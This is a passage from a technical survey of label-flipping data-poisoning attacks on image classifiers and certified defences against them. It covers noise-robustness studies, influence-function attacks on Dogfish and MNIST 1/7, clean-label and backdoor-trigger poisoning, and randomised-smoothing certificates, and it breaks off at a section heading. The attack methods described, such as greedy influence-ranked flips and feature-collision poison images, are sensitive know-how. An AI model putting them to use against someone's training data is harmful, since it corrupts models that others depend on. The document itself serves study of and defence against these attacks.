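An ordinary network can therefore learn an attacker's flipped label instead of treating it as an error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that deep networks are "highly susceptible to label flipping attacks", but the experiment alone does not establish that, because a network can memorise a wrong label for one image without changing its predictions on others. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also observed that their networks still picked up the remaining signal while memorising the noise.

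Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks could learn from data in which wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones. They kept every clean training example and added α copies of each, with labels drawn at random from all the classes. They tried several learning rates at each noise level and used the best.

| Image set | Network | Random labels per clean label (α) | Test accuracy |
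|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer residual | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 18-layer residual | 5 | 70% (correct class among top five guesses) |

Their explanation is that random errors cancel out. A network learns from batches of examples and averages their gradients. With m classes and very large batches, the average loss on an image is proportional to

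*−log ŷ(correct class) − (α/m) Σₖ log ŷ(k)*

where ŷ(k) is the probability the network assigns to class k. The first term pulls the network towards the correct class. The second comes from the random labels and is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, so it weakens the pull towards the correct class without favouring any particular wrong one. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a network directly on this loss, which simulates an infinitely large batch, its accuracy did not fall as α rose.

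To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the networks still needed about 2,000 clean labels with α = 10 and about 10,000 with α = 50. Rolnick and colleagues found that removing correct labels did more harm than adding wrong ones. Their main experiments only add wrong labels, whereas a flip also removes a correct one, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well a network would perform with the same proportion of flips.

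### Recent studies of random flips

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also find that accuracy tends to fall gradually. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) reports that a small vision Transformer scored 68.3% on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, 63.0% with 25% noise and 55.5% with 50%. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a nine-layer convolutional network scored 89.2% on CIFAR-10 with 20% random flips and 81.8% with 50%. Training methods designed for noisy labels can keep accuracy higher. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that training with a modified loss gave 83.2% accuracy with 60% random flips.

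It is less clear whether flipping labels to a similar class does more damage than uniform noise. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes such flips as harder to handle because the wrong labels look plausible. But in the benchmark above, networks did slightly better on CIFAR-10 when 20% of labels were moved to a single paired class than when they were spread over all classes (90.0% against 89.2%). The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes (68.8% against 63.7%).

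Different kinds of model are also difficult to compare. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in a set of 8,054 malware samples. A support vector machine lost little accuracy until more than 60% of the labels were wrong, and a simple neural network did slightly better. Two convolutional networks were much more fragile. However, the convolutional networks took each program as a 64 × 64 image of its first 4,096 instructions, while the other two models used statistics on instruction frequency, so the difference in robustness could come from the inputs rather than the design of the network.

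Some recent work still leaves out deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports label-flipping results on MNIST for two linear models and a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. With 20% of labels flipped, the forest lost less than one percentage point, while the linear models declined noticeably.

### Why chosen flips are different

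Rolnick and colleagues stated that they were modelling a random process, not an adversary, and repeated in their conclusion that their results concern non-adversarial noise. Taking these results as evidence against label-flipping attacks means ignoring both statements.

A simple calculation shows why uniform noise is so mild. Suppose each label has a probability ε of changing to one of the other K − 1 classes, all equally likely. The correct class keeps a share of 1 − ε, and each wrong class receives ε/(K − 1). The correct class remains the most common as long as

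*ε < (K − 1)/K*

which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks reach the best possible accuracy below this threshold as the amount of training data grows without limit. The proof depends on the flips falling evenly, so that the correct label stays in the majority, or at least in the lead, among every group of similar images.

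An attacker can concentrate the flips. A 1% budget on CIFAR-10 is 500 flips. If they are random, about 50 land on each class of 5,000 images, and roughly 1% of the labels near any test image are wrong. An attacker who wants a particular truck image misclassified could spend all 500 on the training images that most resemble it, making nearly every label near it wrong. Zhang, Song and colleagues likewise argue that scattered wrong labels have little effect because the correct labels around them outweigh them, while clusters of wrong labels can produce a wrong boundary.

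Even the most striking result from Rolnick and colleagues depends on a small margin. With α = 100 on MNIST, each image has 101 labels, of which on average 11 are correct and 10 go to each wrong class. Changing one correct label to a chosen wrong class would put that class ahead, 11 to 10. In a separate experiment with α = 20, accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct one. A coordinated change to about 1% of the labels might therefore undo robustness to noise that makes up 99% of the dataset. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Rolnick and colleagues did not run such an attack.

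Resistance to uniform noise may not even extend to other accidental errors. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) presents a medical image classifier that kept 89.8% accuracy on one dataset with half the labels randomly flipped, compared with 58.0% for the best rival. Its designers do not claim to beat their rivals when the flips concentrate on ambiguous images. They say such errors partly follow the real structure of the classes, so their method cannot filter them out as it does random ones.

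The Dogfish result also suggests that it matters a lot which labels are flipped. Flipping 23 labels, or 1.3% of the total, was enough for almost every test image, whereas the random-flip studies commonly flip 20% or more. The comparison is rough because the Dogfish attack targeted one test image at a time and used frozen features.

### The turn to correct-looking labels and triggers

Shafahi and colleagues wrote that most earlier work gave the attacker some control over labels, which ruled out datasets where human reviewers label each example as it appears to them. They argued instead for a "clean-label" attack, in which the attacker makes small changes to an image and an honest reviewer labels it correctly. The attacker could leave the image online for a data-collection program to find.

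They start with a base image b, such as a dog, and a target test image t, such as a fish. They then look for a poisoned image x that minimises

*‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²*

where f gives the network's features and β is a weight. The first term makes x resemble the fish to the network, and the second keeps it looking like the dog to a person. When the owner trains on x with the label "dog", the boundary shifts to include x and usually takes the nearby fish with it.

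With frozen Inception v3 features, one such image was enough to change the targeted prediction in all 1,099 attacks, each on a different dog or fish test image. Test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate partly to the final layer, which had more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801) and so could fit any labels.

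End-to-end training was much harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image failed because the network adjusted its lower layers and moved the image's features back among those of its labelled class. An attack using 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target, succeeded up to 60% of the time. A network trained end to end might isolate a few images with flipped labels in a similar way, although Shafahi and colleagues did not test this.

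They also suggested that control over labels made the problem too easy. An attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, and the network would memorise it. This may have made label attacks look uninteresting, but it does not apply to label flipping as defined here. An attacker who can only relabel existing training images cannot add the target, and must find other images whose labels affect how the network classifies it.

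Trigger attacks drew attention over the same years. In a 2017 attack called BadNets, the attacker plants a backdoor by stamping a trigger on some training images and changing their labels to the target class. Unlike label flipping, such attacks alter the images as well as the labels. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* notes that triggers need less computation than optimised changes to images, though they may be less effective and easier to detect. Researchers could thus show that deep networks were vulnerable without solving the two-level problem. The dates make it reasonable to guess that this drew effort away from label flipping, but none of these authors says so.

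### Would anyone notice the wrong labels?

The case for clean-label attacks depends on the assumption that a reviewer would catch a wrong label. That is reasonable for a small set of clear photographs. A fish labelled "dog" is obvious, and checking all 1,800 Dogfish training images would not take long.

Larger datasets often contain many honest labeling mistakes. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* gives error rates of 18.5% for the food pictures in Food-101N and 38.3% for the clothing pictures in Clothing1M. For CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from crowd workers, the rate is 9.0% when several workers' answers are combined and 40.2% in the worst version. Researchers use these datasets to study noisy labels, so carefully curated datasets probably have lower error rates.

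At a 9.0% error rate, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have about 4,500 wrong labels before any attack. An attacker who flipped 1% of the labels would add 500 more. An owner who found a wrong label would have little reason to suspect an attack, since honest errors would outnumber malicious ones by about nine to one.

The malicious labels might still stand out. Honest workers tend to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, or mislabel blurry pictures. The strongest attacks on support vector machines tended to flip the labels of examples far from the decision boundary, and BadLabel does the same with deep networks. Those examples are often the clearest images, where a wrong label is hardest to explain as an honest mistake. An attacker could choose less conspicuous flips, but would probably need more of them to do the same damage.

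## The 2020 attacks on undefended MNIST and Dogfish classifiers

The 2020 figures for undefended MNIST 1/7 and Dogfish classifiers come from the appendices of a paper about a defence. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked these classifiers "to get a sense of the scale" of the robustness they could prove for their defended ones. Both undefended classifiers had frozen features, so the attacks were in effect on logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

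The attacks mostly used influence functions to choose which labels to flip. These functions estimate how a small change to one training example would alter the loss on one test example. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly for small linear models, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They used it to make small changes to training images and noted that it could also guide attacks on discrete data, but did not try such an attack.

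### The influence of one flip

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z = (x, y) when the model has weights θ. Training finds θ̂, the weights that minimise R(θ), the average loss over the n training examples plus any penalty on large weights. A flip replaces z with z⁻ = (x, 1 − y), which has the same image and the opposite label. To find its effect, imagine making the replacement gradually, by moving a small weight ε from z to z⁻:

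*θ̂(ε) minimises R(θ) + ε L(z⁻, θ) − ε L(z, θ)*

When ε = 0, this is ordinary training on the clean labels. Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so the flip is complete when ε reaches 1/n.

The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes of a function with respect to each weight. It is zero at a minimum, so:

*0 = ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε [∇L(z⁻, θ̂(ε)) − ∇L(z, θ̂(ε))]*

The clean weights satisfy ∇R(θ̂) = 0. If ε is small, the weights move only slightly, and ∇R(θ̂(ε)) is close to H(θ̂(ε) − θ̂). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights gives:

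*θ̂(ε) − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ [∇L(z⁻, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]*

Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss and setting ε = 1/n gives the estimated effect of the whole flip:

*change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z⁻, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]*

Rosenfeld and colleagues leave out the factor 1/n, which does not affect the ranking of the labels.

The bracket measures how flipping the label changes this example's pull on the weights, and H⁻¹ converts that change into a movement of the weights. The same change in pull moves the weights much further in directions where the training images vary little, because the other examples constrain the weights less there. The gradient of the test loss then picks out the part of the movement that affects the loss on the attacker's chosen image.

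Logistic regression makes the formula simpler. If p is the probability that the model gives to class 1, the gradient of the loss on an example is (p − y)x. Subtracting the gradient for the true label from the gradient for the flipped one leaves (2y − 1)x, which is x for a flip from 1 to 0 and −x for a flip from 0 to 1. The estimate becomes:

*change in test loss ≈ (1/n) (y_test − p_test) (2y − 1) x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x*

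For a given test image, the factor (y_test − p_test)/n is the same for every training label, so the attacker can rank the labels by the rest of the expression. That part acts much like the fixed weights in the earlier worked example, except that H changes as the model is refit.

The bracketed term also doesn't depend on the model's confidence in the training example. Removing an example, by contrast, changes the gradient by only (p − y)x, which is tiny if the model already fits the example well. If the model gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.99, flipping the label has 100 times the estimated effect of removing the image. This fits the earlier attacks on support vector machines, which tended to flip examples that the clean model classified by a wide margin.

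### When a flip is too large for the estimate

The formula is exact only for very small changes, and a flip can be a large one. Suppose ten training images have identical features, with nine labeled 1 and one labeled 0. A logistic regression with one weight and no penalty gives each of these images a 0.9 probability of belonging to class 1. Each flip from 1 to 0 lowers that probability by 0.1, so the attacker needs five flips to bring it below one half.

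The table shows the model's score, which is the log-odds of class 1 and is positive when the model predicts class 1. In one column, the estimated effects of all the flips come from the clean model. In the other, the model is retrained after each flip and used to estimate the effect of only the next one.

| Flips | Probability of class 1 | True score | Estimated from the clean model | Estimated from the model one flip earlier |
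|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 2.20 | | |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | −1.14 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.00 | −2.25 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.41 | −3.36 | −0.40 |

An attacker who relied on the clean model would expect two flips to be enough, but the attack would fail. The estimated movement is too large because the clean model is confident, and the loss of a confident logistic regression curves very little. The curvature grows as the model becomes less sure, so recalculating after each flip keeps the estimates close to the actual movement.

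### The attack on Dogfish

The Dogfish attack recalculates in this way. Rosenfeld and colleagues used frozen features from a pretrained Inception network and proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate the influence of each of the 1,800 training images on the loss for a chosen test image.
2. Flip the label with the most influence.
3. Recalculate the influence, using only the final layer to save time, and flip the next label.
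4. After each flip, record which test images the classifier now labels differently. For every test image, keep the successful attack that needed the fewest flips.
5. Try the reverse of each attack, in case it needs fewer flips.

This is a greedy search, like the one Paudice and colleagues ran against linear classifiers in 2018, but it needs far fewer training runs. Their method would refit the classifier 1,800 times to choose the first Dogfish flip, while the influence formula ranks all 1,800 labels using a single fitted model.

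Because of the record-keeping in step 4, label flips aimed at one image could also count as a successful attack on another, so each of the 600 test images had many chances to be misclassified.

The appendix does not define the reverse of an attack, but the phrase most naturally means making the same flips in the opposite order. This could help because a greedy search picks its first flips before it has picked the later ones. If later flips make an early one unnecessary, starting from the end of the list may change the prediction before the early flip is made.

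The mention of using only the final layer to save time suggests that the first ranking also considered the lower layers, which stayed fixed during retraining. If so, the first flip may not have been the best one against the final layer.

### The attack on MNIST 1/7

For MNIST 1/7, Rosenfeld and colleagues ran two attacks on each test image and kept whichever needed fewer flips. One ranked the labels by influence, much as on Dogfish. The other sorted the training images by their distance from the test image in feature space, then flipped their labels one at a time until the prediction changed. They also tried the reverse order.

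Distance is a crude substitute for influence. Koh and Liang had compared the two on the same pair of digits, using logistic regression on raw pixels. Many training sevens made the correct answer for a test seven less likely, because the model treated them as very different from the test image. A simple similarity score between two images can't show this. Pixel values are never negative, so the score can't be negative either, and it would count every training seven as helpful. Relabelling one of those sevens as a "1" would make the correct prediction more secure, and an attack based on distance can't tell which sevens to avoid.

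In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the difference more generally. They show that feature similarity exactly measures the influence of one kind of change, but that change does not depend on the training label. Flipping changes the label, so the attacker cannot determine from similarity alone which way a flip will push the prediction.

### The undefended figures

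The table gives the empirical robust accuracy at each flip budget. The image counts below are the published percentages multiplied by the size of the test set.

| Dataset | Flips | Share of training labels | Undefended accuracy | Test images still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 1 | 0.008% | 99.03% | 2,142 of 2,163 |
| | 10 | 0.08% | 98.15% | 2,123 |
| | 100 | 0.77% | 91.63% | 1,982 |
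| | 500 | 3.8% | 46.74% | 1,011 |
| | 1,000 | 7.7% | 15.03% | 325 |
| | 1,500 | 11.5% | 3.88% | 84 |
| | 2,000 | 15.4% | 0.65% | 14 |
| Dogfish | 1 | 0.06% | 93.67% | 562 of 600 |
| | 10 | 0.56% | 29.33% | 176 |
| | 25 | 1.4% | 0.50% | 3 |

No Dogfish image survived 50 flips.

On MNIST 1/7, the undefended classifier scored 99.1% with clean labels, so one flip was enough to cause an error on only one or two test images. On Dogfish, Koh and Liang had used the same kind of network with clean labels and classified 591 of the 600 test images correctly. If the 2020 classifier was equally accurate, one flip was enough to cause an error on about 29 images, or 5% of the test set.

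These numbers look less alarming than those Koh and Liang got on Dogfish by changing pixels. They altered training images too slightly for a person to see the difference, and again attacked each test image separately with the lower layers frozen. Altering one training image changed the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images, and altering two changed it on 77%. Altering ten changed it on all but one test image, whereas ten label flips left it unchanged on 176.

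An attacker who alters pixels can move an image's features in whatever direction does the most damage, while one who flips labels has only 1,800 fixed changes to choose from. Koh and Liang, who altered pixels, also refined each change over 100 rounds of retraining. These advantages probably explain part of the difference, but a better choice of flips might have narrowed it.

### Why Dogfish falls so much sooner

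It took 2,000 flips to bring MNIST 1/7 below 1%, 80 times the 25 needed for Dogfish. MNIST 1/7 has only about seven times as many training images, so training set size alone does not explain the gap. As a share of the training set, MNIST 1/7 still needed 11 times as many flips (15.4% against 1.4%). The share is probably the fairer comparison, since the 2012 attacks on linear support vector machines needed to flip a roughly constant share of labels as the training set grew.

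The number of features per image probably causes much of the remaining gap. As Shafahi and colleagues noted, Inception's 2,048 features outnumber the Dogfish training images, which lets the final layer fit almost any labels. For MNIST 1/7, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 50 features in their own classifier. If the undefended network's final layer used about as many, it had about 260 training images per feature, compared with fewer than one for Dogfish.

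Statisticians measure this with leverage, which is how much a model's prediction on a training example depends on that example's own label. In ordinary least-squares fitting, the average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of examples, up to a maximum of 1. That is 0.4% for 50 features and 13,007 images. With 2,048 features and 1,800 images, it would normally be 100%, because the model could reproduce every label exactly. A penalty on large weights lowers the leverage, and logistic regression does not follow the formula exactly, but neither would eliminate such a large difference.

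Koh and Liang saw something similar in their Dogfish attacks. The most effective changes moved a training image's features in a direction where the other training images hardly varied, so those images did little to constrain the boundary in that direction. They expected attacks to become harder as the training set grew.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that more complex datasets or classifiers are more susceptible. Photographs of dogs and fish vary more than handwritten ones and sevens. But the two datasets also differ in size and features, so the two accuracy curves can't show which differences are responsible. Repeating the MNIST attack with only 1,800 training images, or compressing the Dogfish features to 50 numbers, would help separate the causes.

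The MNIST attack may also have been further from optimal. A poor choice early in a greedy search affects every later choice, and attacks on MNIST 1/7 often used hundreds of flips. Some of the apparent robustness of MNIST 1/7 could come from the suboptimal attack.

### How accurate the estimates were for these classifiers

Rosenfeld and colleagues used influence estimates only to choose which labels to flip. They counted an attack as successful when the classifier's prediction changed, not when the formula predicted that it would. Errors in the estimates could waste flips or miss an attack but could not produce a false success, so they can only make the undefended classifiers look more robust than they are.

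Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, show how much it matters to check the estimates by retraining. They studied logistic regression on loan records and four text datasets. For each test example, they ranked the training labels once and added up their estimated effects until the total was large enough to change the prediction. The resulting sets often contained fewer than 2% of the training labels. When they changed those labels and retrained the model, the prediction changed in 87% of cases for hate speech but in only about half for essay grades. The method picks the smallest set that is estimated to work, so even a slight overestimate makes it fail.

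Influence functions are most accurate on models like the 2020 targets. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, removed the 500 most influential images one at a time, and found that the estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) also found very small errors for regularised logistic regression on two medical datasets.

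Dogfish is a harder case because it has more features than training images. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested influence functions on it, using the same Inception features and 1,800 images, by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training images and refitting the model. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removals unless the penalty on large weights was strong. Dividing each image's estimate by one minus its leverage largely corrected the error.

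An attacker needs influence estimates to rank images correctly more than to get the size of each influence right. Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that the rankings so often work because the order hardly changes when most images need a similar correction. The estimates can still get the order wrong, as they did for groups of images in a set of cats and dogs.

Their correction also does not apply to label flips. Removing an image removes its contribution to the Hessian, so the loss on the remaining images has less curvature than the formula assumes. A flipped image stays in the training set, and in logistic regression its contribution to the Hessian is proportional to p(1 − p)xxᵀ, which is the same for either label. The error comes instead from changes in p as the weights move, and it can be in the opposite direction, as it was with the ten identical images above. The tests therefore do not establish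 whether influence overestimates or underestimates the effect of a flip on Dogfish.

Li and colleagues confirmed that larger changes make the rankings worse. As they gradually increased the extra weight on a training example in logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the estimated ranking agreed less with the ranking from refitting the model. This is a good reason to recalculate after every flip, as the Dogfish attack did. Theory is also improving. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) derives how influence is distributed when the numbers of features and examples are similar, though it assumes Gaussian data.

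### Influence in networks that train every layer

The same attack would be much less reliable against end-to-end training. Koh and Liang did find a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in a convolutional network, but that network had only 2,616 weights.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed them one at a time and briefly retrained the network after each removal. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All the networks had a penalty on large weights.

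| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | | |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The median-loss columns are probably more relevant to an attacker, who starts with images that the network classifies correctly. In those columns, the ranking for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was little better than a random order.

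Training without the penalty on large weights also lowered the small network's correlation on the highest-loss MNIST image from 0.87 to 0.35. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15, but they doubted their reference values because training the network a little longer changed the losses even with no image removed. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures researchers use to check the estimates.

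Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three causes. A network retrained from random weights may reach a different solution. The usual calculation adds a term to make the Hessian invertible, which keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones. People also normally stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training. The linear approximation contributed less when they removed a single example, but its error rose sharply as they removed more.

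They conclude that influence functions give good estimates of how the network would change if it lost an example but had to keep its other predictions much as they were. For a 20-layer residual network on MNIST, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.76 with this change, but −0.06 with the effect of retraining from scratch. This is reassuring for someone looking for mislabelled images, but it doesn't help an attacker whose victim trains a new network from scratch on the poisoned labels.

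More accurate methods now exist. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiate through the entire training run instead of approximating its result. They fixed the starting weights and data order, then removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Their predictions of a nine-layer residual network's losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. An attacker would seldom know the victim's starting weights, but could average the estimates over several sets of weights.

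MAGIC still requires heavy computation because it needs a separate run for every prediction. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that covering the CIFAR-10 test set would take 10,000 runs, and they propose two methods that estimate the influences from fewer. *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluates influence functions on language models and describes the functions as highly sensitive to randomness in retraining and prone to miss the combined effects of groups of examples.

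Nearly all of these tests remove examples, often at random, whereas an attacker carefully chooses which labels to change. A method that predicts the effects of random removals well may do worse on the most damaging flips. If an influence-based attack on an end-to-end network needed many flips, it would be hard to tell whether the network was robust or the influence ranking was poor.

### How far the attacks could be improved

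Better attacks than these rudimentary ones could lower Dogfish accuracy at 25 flips by at most half a percentage point, but they might lower MNIST 1/7 accuracy at 100 flips far below 91.63%.

The one-flip figures would be easy to check exhaustively. Refitting the final layer once for each of the 1,800 Dogfish labels, with that label flipped, would reveal every successful single flip for all 600 test images. For MNIST 1/7, the same check would take 13,007 refits. With more flips, there are soon too many combinations to check.

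### Frozen layers, separate attacks and missing datasets

Freezing the lower layers limits which classifiers the figures apply to, but it does not bias the figures for the classifiers that Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked. Koh and Liang note that freezing these layers is fairly common in computer vision, so the results are relevant to anyone who reuses a pretrained network and retrains its final layer.

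These results could overstate or understate the damage to a network trained end to end. Its lower layers might isolate the flipped labels, but they might also learn worse features from them. The undefended networks had learned their features from clean data that the attacker could not alter. For Dogfish, that data probably included correctly labelled dogs and fish, since Inception is usually trained on ImageNet, the source of the Dogfish images. A network that had to learn everything from 1,800 images, some with flipped labels, would lack this protection.

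Each attack targeted a single test image, so the reported accuracies are probably lower than any single poisoned model's would be. There is some evidence that one change to the training data can affect several related images. Koh and Liang altered one training image to attack 30 photographs of the same dog, and the prediction changed on 16 of them. Those photographs had far more in common than the images in a whole test set do, and the attack changed pixels instead of a label. The 2020 results do not include a comparable test with label flips.

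Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested their defence on the full ten-digit MNIST and on CIFAR-10, but their results for those datasets don't include an undefended classifier. This does not bias the MNIST 1/7 and Dogfish figures, but it leaves no baseline for a task with more than two classes. With ten classes, an attacker can aim for whichever wrong answer is easiest to reach, which might reduce the number of flips needed. CIFAR-10 has 28 times as many training images as Dogfish, which might increase the number.

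## The first certified defence and its comparison with the undefended results, 2020

In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues built a classifier that gives each test image's prediction a certificate against up to r label flips, without assuming anything about how the data are distributed. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that the "certified defenses" Steinhardt and colleagues published in 2017 bounded only overall accuracy.

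### Voting over noisy labels

The defence adapts randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had popularised in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) as protection against small changes to test images. In that version, a classifier labels many noisy copies of a test image and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the result when a large majority of them receive the same label.

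To protect against label flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues add the noise to the training labels instead:

1. Flip each training label independently with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the resulting labels and record its prediction for the test image.
3. Repeat with new random flips, and return the prediction that wins the most votes.

An attacker who changes r labels makes some noisy lists of labels more likely and others less likely. If the winning class has a large share p of the vote and r is small, that class will still have more than half the vote.

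The owner computes the certificate from the labels they have, which an attacker may already have changed. If the attacker flipped at most r of them, the clean labels are within r flips of the owner's labels and would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, but it would also have been wrong with the clean labels, as Rosenfeld (2020) notes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*.

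### From a share of the vote to a number of flips

Let μ be the distribution of noisy label lists that starts from the original labels, and let ρ be the distribution that starts from the attacker's labels, which differ in r places. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

*KL(ρ‖μ) = Σ ρ(list) log(ρ(list)/μ(list)), summed over all possible lists*

The noise acts on each label independently, so the total is a sum over single labels. Labels that the attacker left alone contribute nothing. For a flipped label, the attacker's value has probability 1 − q under ρ and q under μ, and the original value has the reverse. Each flipped label therefore contributes:

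*(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)*

With r flips, the divergence is r times this amount.

The next step is to find how much divergence the attacker needs. The winning class has a share p of the vote under μ, and the attacker must reduce it to one half or less under ρ. Sorting the lists into those that vote for the winning class and those that don't cannot increase the divergence. The attacker therefore needs at least the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability p:

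*½ log(1/(2p)) + ½ log(1/(2(1 − p))) = −½ log(4p(1 − p))*

Rosenfeld and colleagues take this threshold from a general result by Dvijotham and colleagues in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. The prediction can't change if r flips produce less divergence than the threshold. Rearranging gives the certificate:

*r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))*

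Suppose that q = 0.3 and the winning class gets 99.9% of the vote, so p = 0.999. The numerator is log(0.003996) = −5.52, and the denominator is 2 × 0.4 × log(0.3/0.7) = −0.678. Their ratio is 8.15, so the formula certifies 8 flips.

The same share of the vote certifies more flips when there is more noise. With p = 0.999, the formula certifies 551 flips at q = 0.475 but none at q = 0.0001. More noise also makes such a large majority harder to reach, because each classifier learns from less accurate labels. The owner has to balance these two effects when choosing q.

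### A tighter count

The KL formula is simple but certifies less than the vote supports. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived the largest certificate that can be proved from p and q alone. They group the noisy inputs by how much the attacker's change raises or lowers their probability. They then assume the worst case, in which the votes against the winning class all come from the inputs whose probability rises most.

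The earlier toy classifier, with five training labels weighted from 0.30 down to 0.10, shows the difference. With q = 0.1, class 1 wins 96.6% of the vote, and the KL formula gives r ≤ 0.58, which certifies no flips. Yet one flip is provably harmless, because it can make a noisy list at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely, so the losing share of 3.4% can rise to at most 30%. Two flips on the largest weights do change the smoothed prediction, so the tighter count of one is exact here.

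For q = 0.3 and p = 0.999, the tighter method certifies 14 flips, compared with 8 for the formula. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that it certified about twice as many at q = 0.4, though it can require a lot of computation in advance for a large training set.

### Replacing thousands of training runs with a weighted sum

Neither certificate is useful unless the owner can find p. The usual way is to sample, but here each sample requires training a new classifier. Rosenfeld notes that a meaningful bound would take thousands of them. Even if 3,000 classifiers all agreed, the owner could conclude with 95% confidence only that the losing share is below about 0.1%.

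Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using frozen features and fitting the final layer by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual labels. Let X be the matrix of training features, h the features of the test image, and y the list of labels, each 0 or 1. With a penalty λ on large weights, the fitted weights are:

*β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy*

The score for the test image is hᵀβ, which the same algebra turns into a weighted sum of the training labels:

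*score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h*

The classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least 0.5. The weights α depend on the images and λ but not directly on the labels, so the owner computes them once. Retraining on new labels then requires only one weighted sum.

The sum also makes sampling unnecessary. Write S for the score with noisy labels y′. If S ≤ ½, then e^{t(½ − S)} is at least 1 for any positive t, so the probability of this event can't exceed the average of that exponential. Because the noise is independent, the average splits into a product:

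*P(S ≤ ½) ≤ e^{t/2} × E[e^{−tα₁y₁′}] × … × E[e^{−tαₙyₙ′}]*

This is a Chernoff bound. Each factor is the average of two known numbers, and a standard numerical method quickly finds the t that gives the smallest bound. The result is an upper limit on the share of votes for class 0, and so a lower limit on p when class 1 wins. Unlike a sampled estimate, it cannot be wrong by chance, but it can be loose. For the toy classifier with q = 0.1, the best Chernoff bound on the losing share is 21.7%, compared with the true 3.4%, and neither method can then certify a flip. Chernoff bounds usually work better when a sum has many small terms.

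The proof has a small gap in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ with a formula that includes the error of a least-squares fit to the training labels. An attacker's flips would change that error, and therefore also change λ and the weights α, which the proof treats as fixed. An owner could close the gap by choosing λ without using the labels.

### Why Dogfish needed high-precision arithmetic

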